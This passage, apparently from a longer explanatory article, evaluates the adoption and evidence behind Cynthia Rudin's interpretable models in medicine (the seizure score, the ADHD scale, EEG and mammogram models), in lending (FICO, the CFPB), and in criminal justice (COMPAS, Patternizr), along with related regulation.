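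Other groups have tried the score on shorter or simpler recordings. Physician's Weekly reports a multicentre study of 240 rapid-response EEGs, in which the score from the first hour had an AUC of 0.85, no worse than with continuous EEG. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (2025), Hsiao, Chang and colleagues in Taiwan applied the score to routine recordings that mostly lasted 20 to 30 minutes. Seizures followed within a day in 12% of cases with a score of 1 and in all five cases with a score of 4 or more. But 44% of the 670 recordings received the point for a past seizure and only 12% received the next most common point, so much of the score's predictive power may have come from the patient's history.

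### Hospital use and savings

Kingery reports that after a year at Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of Wisconsin, the score had cut monitoring time per patient by 63.6%, saved $6.1 million and made it possible to monitor "nearly three times as many patients". The last figure may be a calculated capacity, since the same machines can serve 2.7 times as many people if each patient needs 36.4% of the former hours. The often-repeated saving of $54 million a year is the researchers' projection for all American hospitals.

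In 2019 the team won an award from the Analytics Society of INFORMS, a professional association for operations research and analytics. INFORMS's *Society presents 2019 Innovative Applications in Analytics Award* (2019) praises the application but gives no figure for savings. CURE Epilepsy (2019), a charity that reported on the award, said that the hospitals had saved more than $7 million and that the number of patients treated had doubled. These accounts do not establish a precise figure for the savings.

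Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, give a more detailed account from a Texas hospital system with no evident connection to the developers. They added the score to EEG reports in January 2025 and compared the next four months with the previous two. They aimed to cut monitoring by 30% in patients with scores up to 2, and report a cut of 22.5%. That figure matches the fall from December, when monitoring was longest at 28 hours, to February, when it was shortest at 21.7. The average of the monthly figures fell by about 17%. Doctors also followed the recommended schedule only loosely. Patients with a score of 0 were still monitored for 16.4 hours on average, down from 22.4, although the schedule recommends one hour.

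Valaparla and colleagues report no seizures in their low-risk group, but they had excluded everyone who had a seizure during monitoring. However, all 18 patients excluded for seizures after the change had scored above 2 in their first hour, so none of them would have had their monitoring stopped early under the schedule. Clio Rubinos, a neurologist at the University of North Carolina, likewise told VJNeurology in *The 2HELPS2B score* (2025) that monitoring hours fell among low-risk patients without compromising seizure detection.

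The number of hospitals using the score is uncertain. Westover, who helped develop it, estimates in Duke Today's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (2025) that "at least 90 percent" of hospitals with EEG in intensive care will use it, but no survey supports the number. The Texas system, a high-level epilepsy centre, built the score into its reports only in 2025, which suggests that routine use may be less common than he thinks. Duke's claim that the score saves lives is plausible, since untreated seizures can damage the brain, but these studies measured monitoring time and seizures, not the score's effect on survival.

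Still, several hospitals have evidently put one of Rudin's methods into practice. Westover attributes part of the spread to the score's simplicity, and doctors can recall the items from its name, so they need no software. But the score did not replace a black box, so a hospital can adopt it without taking a position on whether interpretable models should replace black boxes. "There was no model to do this before," Rudin told Duke Today.

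### The ADHD questionnaire

RiskSLIM also produced a World Health Organization questionnaire that screens adults for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In a 2017 *JAMA Psychiatry* paper, Ustun and colleagues used interviews with 337 people to reduce 29 questions to six. Respondents say how often each problem occurs, from "never" to "very often", and the answers are worth different numbers of points. A total of 14 or more is a positive result.

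In the general population, the ADHD scale flagged an estimated 91.4% of people with ADHD (its sensitivity) and cleared an estimated 96.0% of people without it (its specificity). In a separate sample of 300 people, drawn from patients at a New York ADHD clinic and primary care controls, sensitivity was 91.9% but specificity was only 74.0%.

Ballmann, Kölle and colleagues (2022) tested a German translation on 262 patients from general practices and an ADHD clinic. They found nearly the same pattern, with 95.6% sensitivity and 72.3% specificity. The lower specificity matters a great deal because only about 3% of German adults have ADHD. Among 1,000 adults, a test with these rates would flag 29 of the 30 who have ADHD and about 269 who do not, so only about one positive result in ten would be correct. That proportion is probably higher in ordinary practice, because the study recruited many people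 with suspected ADHD or related conditions, who are harder to tell apart.

Results vary more in other languages. Ballmann and colleagues cite a French study that used a new cutoff and found 84.3% sensitivity and 91.9% specificity, and an Italian study that tested only adolescent boys and found 75% and 65%. A Turkish study, also with a different cutoff, reported 85.1% and 89.5%. In *Psychometric properties of the Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale (ASRS-5) Portuguese version*, Araújo, Macedo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 792 adults and found that the six answers fit together well, but did not check them against diagnoses.

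The optimised scale may not be much better than its predecessor. In the German study, the older six-question version had lower sensitivity (87.6%) but higher specificity (85.1%). That comparison favours the older version because it was part of the procedure used to make the reference diagnosis. The new scale is a good example of Rudin's methods spreading across countries, but it replaced another short questionnaire, so its spread is little evidence about black boxes.

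### Models that read EEGs and mammograms

2HELPS2B leaves the hardest step, recognising the patterns in an EEG, to a person. A later model from Rudin's group helps by sorting samples into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". It also shows the person similar recordings from its training data, much as a prototype network does with parts of photographs. According to Lab Manager, the group used EEGs from over 2,700 patients, labelled by more than 120 experts.

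Barnett, Guo, Jing and colleagues published a test of the model in *NEJM AI* in 2024. Eight medical professionals classified 100 samples with and without its help, and their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with it. Duke University's *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives* (2024) says the model "almost doubles" accuracy, but accuracy rose by about half.

This is a large improvement, though its size is uncertain with only eight readers. It also doesn't show that interpretability helped, because a black box that displayed only its answer might have raised accuracy just as much if the answer was usually right. Separating the effect of the predictions from that of the similar recordings would take a third condition, in which readers get the same predictions without the recordings. The apartment-price experiments had such a condition and showed no general advantage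 for the clear model. An EEG study of this kind should include many samples that the model gets wrong, because the main hope for the similar recordings is that a reader will see a poor match and reject the answer.

For mammograms, the group started from Mirai, an existing black-box neural network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues suspected that Mirai relied on differences between the left and right breasts. In *Radiology* in 2024, they presented AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's early layers but replaces the later ones with a measure of how much matching regions of the two breasts differ. A radiologist can see which region raised the predicted risk, although the numbers being compared still come from an ordinary neural network.

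They compared the models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients. AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year and 0.66 within five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), an account of a talk by Rudin, says that the simpler model performed "nearly as well". However, both gaps were statistically significant and nearly three times the loss in the seizure score. Given 100 pairs of women, each with one who will develop cancer and one who will not, Mirai would assign the higher risk to the woman who develops cancer in about five more pairs than AsymMirai would. The two models' risk scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so asymmetry seems to account for much of what Mirai does, but far from all of it, which is useful to know even if a clinic keeps using the black box.

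Another of the group's models assesses breast masses that a radiologist has already found. It first classifies the edge of the mass, since a spiky edge is more suggestive of cancer than a smooth one, and then estimates whether the mass is cancerous. In a 2025 *PLOS One* paper, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues tested it on two outside groups of 207 and 58 women. It classified edges less accurately than on its original data, as did the black-box models tested alongside it. The accuracy of its cancer predictions fell less, and the model still focused on the relevant parts of the mass. Interpretability did not prevent the usual drop in accuracy on new patients. A radiologist might be able to notice such a drop by checking the model's descriptions of the edges, but the study did not test this.

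### Medical opinion on explanations

Several prominent medical critics distrust post hoc explanations, as Rudin does, but don't share her remedy. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, published in *Science* in 2021, Babic, Gerke and colleagues distinguish interpretable models from explained black boxes much as she does. They argue that an explanation from a second algorithm gives doctors a false sense of understanding. But they advise regulators to worry less about explanations and more about safety and effectiveness, with well-designed clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices.

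Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* the same year. A heat map on a chest X-ray may show which area led a network to predict pneumonia, but not which features of that area mattered. The doctor has to guess, and may assume that the network relied on the same features a doctor would. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals, and see explanation methods as more useful to developers and auditors than to a doctor deciding about one patient.

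The philosopher Alex John London had made a broader argument in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019, one that also applies to inherently interpretable models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories have often led doctors to adopt treatments that failed. London therefore puts proven accuracy first. He recommends that doctors use a system only for the specific tasks on which it has been shown to be reliable.

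London and Rudin need not disagree about the seizure score, where the simple model lost little accuracy and there was no established black box to replace. AsymMirai is a harder case because London's argument favours Mirai unless someone shows that radiologists make better decisions with the simpler model, and nobody has. The comparison with aspirin is weak, though, because a tablet is the same in every hospital, while the breast-mass study shows that a model's accuracy can change with the patients and the equipment. An interpretable model may help doctors notice the change, but it would be safer to test any model at each new site, interpretable or not.

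American regulation is closer to London's position than to Rudin's. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does not require AI devices to be inherently interpretable, and makers can supply the information it asks for even when the model is a black box. In transparency principles issued with Canadian and British regulators in 2024, the FDA asks makers to communicate a device's purpose, development and performance, but its logic only "when available". In draft guidance of January 2025 on AI devices, it asks for a description of the model and its data, and for test results that include different groups of patients.

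A 2016 law gives software makers some reason to show how their models reach recommendations. Under the law, certain software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as EEGs, so neither AsymMirai nor the EEG-reading model could qualify, however clear its reasoning was.

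## Lending, criminal justice and public policy

American lenders, unlike doctors, have a legal reason to care about interpretability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific reasons. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, held a competition on explaining credit models. It released about 10,000 applications from homeowners who wanted to borrow against their homes, with 23 facts about each applicant. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years and explain their predictions.

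### The FICO competition

Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin later made the competition famous in their essay *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). In their account, the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and Rudin's team "did not follow the rules" because it sent in an interpretable model. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) give a milder account in the team's original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. They write that FICO asked for an explainable model and did not necessarily require the whole model to be interpretable. Rudin's team was probably not the only one to submit an interpretable model. First prize went to Sanjeeb Dash and two colleagues at IBM, whose published method builds short sets of if-then rules.

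Rudin's team, which included Chaofan Chen and Tong Wang, built a "two-layer additive risk model". The first layer sets thresholds for each fact about an applicant and adds points for each one crossed. One such fact is an outside estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, where higher is better. Everyone with an estimate on file starts at −1.094 points. An estimate below 81 adds 0.768, one below 76 adds another 0.595, one below 71 another 0.748, and one below 64 another 0.782. An applicant with an estimate of 65 therefore has 1.017 points, and one with an estimate of 33 has 1.799. The added points are never negative, so a worse estimate cannot lower the predicted risk, a condition FICO had requested.

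The model sorts the facts into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, and turns each group's points into a separate probability of default. The second layer converts a weighted sum of these ten probabilities into the final one. Anyone can follow the arithmetic from start to finish on a website the team built. The outside estimate is a partial exception, because it summarizes other risk markers and the model takes it as given.

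In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the model with many others. They trained each model on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The table gives the average accuracy for some of the models, first with the original facts as inputs and then with the facts cut into steps.

| Model | Original facts | Facts cut into steps |
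|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | – | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| XGBoost (a sum of many small decision trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the steps, which help every model. The two-layer design adds less than a point over logistic regression that uses the same steps. XGBoost gains more than two points from them, which is slightly odd because decision trees choose their own cut-offs. This may mean that the researchers didn't tune the black boxes as hard as a bank would. Even so, the interpretable model performed at least as well as every black box they tried.

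FICO gave Rudin's team a special recognition award. Its vice president Jari Koister said the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable" (FICO's announcement), whereas Rudin's team had argued that a complex algorithm was unnecessary.

One dataset can refute the claim that credit scoring always needs a black box, but it cannot establish that simple models are always sufficient, especially as this one was favourable to them. About half of the applicants defaulted, after a screening that FICO did not describe, and Chen and colleagues call the group particularly challenging to predict. Noisy outcomes like these tend to shrink the advantage of complex models. A large bank has many more records, often hundreds of inputs, and a much lower default rate. It may also find combinations of inputs that matter. For instance, a missed payment may be a weaker warning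 on a card the customer rarely uses than on one in constant use, but an additive model gives both the same points unless someone builds the distinction into its inputs.

### What lenders use

Berk Ustun, an associate of Rudin's, co-founded Petal, which offered credit cards to people with little credit history and assessed them partly on the money moving through their bank accounts. This doesn't show that customers could understand Petal's model. Rudin gave a keynote at a Bank of England conference in 2021 and spoke at a Philadelphia Fed conference that November, where she warned on a slide that explaining a black box "gives it unnecessary authority". These invitations suggest interest in her work, but lenders' practices would be better evidence of her influence.

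Among people working at banks, Agus Sudjianto, who led model risk management at Wells Fargo, has taken the position closest to Rudin's. In a 2021 paper, *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, he and Aijun Zhang recommend inherently interpretable models in general, because black boxes with post hoc explanations can be harder to defend to regulators. They share Rudin's conclusion, but the work developed separately. Sudjianto's team published an "explainable neural network" with an additive structure in June 2018, some months before Rudin's paper against explaining black boxes first appeared. Chen and colleagues, from Rudin's own team, object that the bank's actual model is proprietary and that the published design does not seem to guarantee that predicted risk rises with the risk factors.

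The best recent account of general practice is FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the non-profit research group drafted in discussion with large banks. Some lenders rely mainly on restricting a model's form, and proponents call the resulting models "inherently interpretable". Most combine such restrictions with post hoc tools, though the balance varies widely. For example, they may cap the depth of the trees and then use Shapley values to identify which inputs counted against an applicant. FinRegLab treats both approaches as legitimate and sees real gains in accuracy from more flexible models.

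Lenders have accepted part of Rudin's argument about faithfulness. To write refusal notices, some companies at first fitted a second, simpler model to the black box's predictions and explained that model instead. Rudin criticizes almost exactly this method, and FinRegLab now reports wide agreement that it is too inaccurate for the purpose. But lenders mostly responded by adopting better post hoc tools. In tests that FinRegLab ran with Stanford economists, some of these tools reliably identified the inputs that mattered to a model's predictions and others did not. FinRegLab also cites Rudin and Radin's essay in an online guide to credit models, so the people advising lenders know her argument, but they present interpretable models as one option among several.

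Commercial incentives may explain some of this. In their 2018 entry, Chen and colleagues wondered whether FICO might prefer a "secret sauce", and admitted that they had perhaps served its customers' needs better than its own. An interpretable model also doesn't automatically produce a good refusal notice. For one demonstration applicant, with a predicted risk of 95.2%, their model gives four main reasons. Two of them are that the average age of the applicant's accounts is no more than 48 months, and that it is no more than 69 months. Both are faithful to the model, but the second adds nothing because the first implies it. Lenders that use black-box models face the same problem and often merge similar reasons, which risks making them vague.

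For about three years, American regulators officially shared some of Rudin's doubts about post hoc explanation. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they may not use a model too complex for them to give accurate reasons for refusing credit. A note adds that post hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The CFPB does not cite Rudin, and its legal sources are decades older than her argument. Its conclusion is also weaker than hers, because a lender that could validate its explanations could keep using a black box even if an equally accurate interpretable model existed.

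The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders still have a legal duty to give specific and accurate reasons, but that duty has never required them to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A notice can therefore be lawful without explaining how the model works.

### COMPAS

COMPAS is a risk score used by American courts and jails. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), has kept the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Part of its evidence was a statistical analysis in which black defendants had higher scores than others of the same sex, age group and criminal history. Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the charge of bias in its published response.

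Rudin, Caroline Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out part of the formula from ProPublica's data. According to the company's guide for practitioners, each additional year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues plotted defendants' scores against their ages and looked at the lowest scores at each age. These should belong to people with no earlier arrests or other factors that raise the score, so the lower edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. The edge was curved. For the general score, it falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 a year after 50.

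This matters for the charge of racial bias because age and race are correlated in the data. ProPublica had sorted people into three broad age groups, which approximate the effect of age poorly for young people, and adjusting poorly for age can produce what looks like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the COMPAS scores and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race to their best method reduced its typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

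They call this a hypothesis, and there is a large gap in the evidence because they had no data on the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use, which may correlate with race and influence the score a good deal. The result also leaves open whether COMPAS is fair. ProPublica had also complained that the score's mistakes fell unequally on black and white defendants, and Rudin and colleagues show that a score using only age would be just as unfair by that standard.

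In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues quote Northpointe's reply that they had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a technical one. They answer, "It is an equation!" They add that the reply seems to confirm their finding, since the company mentions transformations of the variables that its guide leaves out. But Northpointe was right about some details. The score for violent crime uses at most 26 of the questionnaire's 137 items, and equivant had complained in 2018 that critics counted all 137 as inputs, when most concern a defendant's needs. The company also said it counts arrests, where Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the lower edge of one of their plots became somewhat clearer.

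According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe also said that COMPAS is a logistic regression with a few transformed inputs. If so, it is a black box only because the company keeps it secret, and publishing the formula would largely solve the problem. The dispute is good evidence for openness, since the secrecy misled both journalists and readers of the official guide, but it is much weaker evidence on whether courts should avoid complicated models.

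Transparency does not prevent mistakes either. Rudin and colleagues list people with long records and very low scores for violence, including one with 22 arrests who received the lowest possible score. They suspect errors in the data but cannot check. But in their most alarming example, a Californian defendant who killed a bystander after his release, the score was simple and transparent, and someone had entered the wrong criminal history. Anyone who checks for such an error can find it more easily in a simple score.

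Rudin also argues that courts gain nothing from complexity. One rule list from her group predicts rearrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as black boxes on the Broward County data, though she doesn't recommend using it in court. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, warn against treating these data as a standard test, because researchers who do so often ignore the complexities of the criminal justice system. Matching black boxes on the Broward data is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform in another court.

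Many American courts already use simple, published scores. A private foundation introduced one of these, the nine-input Public Safety Assessment, in 2013, so Rudin's later papers did not influence its design. COMPAS also remains in use despite her papers. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* recently evaluated four years of its use at a jail in New Mexico. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who agrees with Rudin, wrote in 2020 that the lesson about simple models "has been lost on many criminal justice decision makers".

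### From Series Finder to Patternizr

One of Rudin's projects reached a large police force in altered form. Tong Wang and Rudin developed Series Finder with police analysts in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and published it in 2013. It looks for burglaries by the same offender or group. An analyst enters a few crimes that seem related, and the program adds the most similar crime on file, then the next, until no remaining crime is similar enough. Similarity is a weighted average over features such as distance, time of day and means of entry. The program learns one set of weights from series that analysts identified previously. It adjusts a second set to the current series, so if a burglar always climbs through windows, the means of entry counts for more.

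Alex Chohlas-Wood and Evan Levine later developed Patternizr at New York's police department and described it in 2019. An investigator chooses a robbery, burglary or theft, and the program ranks other crimes by how likely they are to belong to the same pattern. The department adopted Series Finder's formulation of the problem, so Patternizr also starts from a known crime and learns what counts as similar from patterns that analysts found by hand, here over about ten years. But it compares pairs of crimes with random forests instead of an interpretable weighted average.

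That choice is easier to defend here than in sentencing. An investigator can read the two crime reports and judge whether they match, so a bad suggestion mostly wastes time. But it could still do harm if it led police to link an innocent suspect to a series of crimes.

### A rule against unnecessary black boxes

Rudin wants governments to turn her advice into a rule. In IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, an article from an Australian association of data analysts, she proposes that "no black box algorithm is used for a high-stakes decision" when an interpretable model is equally accurate. The rule is milder than the slogan "stop explaining black boxes". It would have ruled out a black box for FICO's data, but would let a hospital keep Mirai, the black box for mammograms, because the more interpretable version is less accurate.

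A regulator would have to decide how close in accuracy counts as equal and who has to search for the interpretable alternative. A company that sells a black box has little reason to search hard. In her 2019 paper, Rudin suggests a weaker rule that partly deals with this by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The company could still put little effort into those methods, but it would have to publish a figure that others could try to beat.

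For criminal cases, Garrett and Rudin go further in *The Right to a Glass Box*, a 2024 article in the *Cornell Law Review*. They argue that judges have let companies and prosecutors withhold how AI works partly because they assume that secret or complex systems are more accurate. If they are not, the state has little justification for limiting a defendant's right to examine the evidence. Garrett and Rudin therefore propose a presumption in favour of interpretable AI and would make the government justify any exception. Their argument covers risk scores, face recognition and the analysis of mixed DNA samples. It is strongest for risk scores, where simple models have matched complex ones, and weakest for face recognition, because neural networks perform best on images.

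The American government came closest to this position in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022. In high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, the Blueprint recommends building explanation into a system's design and using "only fully transparent models". This is stricter than Rudin's own rule because it makes no exception for a more accurate black box. In other settings, the Blueprint allows simplified explanations if they are scientifically sound.

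There is some evidence of a direct connection. Garrett and Rudin wrote to the White House in 2021, and an appendix to the Blueprint lists them among the many people and organisations that answered a White House request for information on biometric technology. Officials therefore had their views before they published a sentence that closely resembles them. This doesn't show that the sentence came from the letter, and other respondents also asked for transparency. The Blueprint has no legal force.

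The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding but does not contain Rudin's rule. It classes systems that score people's creditworthiness, and several kinds used by police and courts, as high-risk. Article 13 requires their makers to design them to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available", which could include post hoc explanation. Article 86 lets people seriously affected by a decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these articles requires anyone to look for an interpretable model, or to prefer one that is equally accurate. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026,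 but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

A 2019 Idaho law goes further than the AI Act on secrecy. It requires the risk scores that courts use before trial to be transparent, opens the records behind them to public inspection, and bars their makers from claiming trade secrets to withhold information from a defendant. Legislators passed it before Rudin's paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A company could comply by publishing a model with thousands of decision trees, even if the defendant could not follow how it made its prediction.
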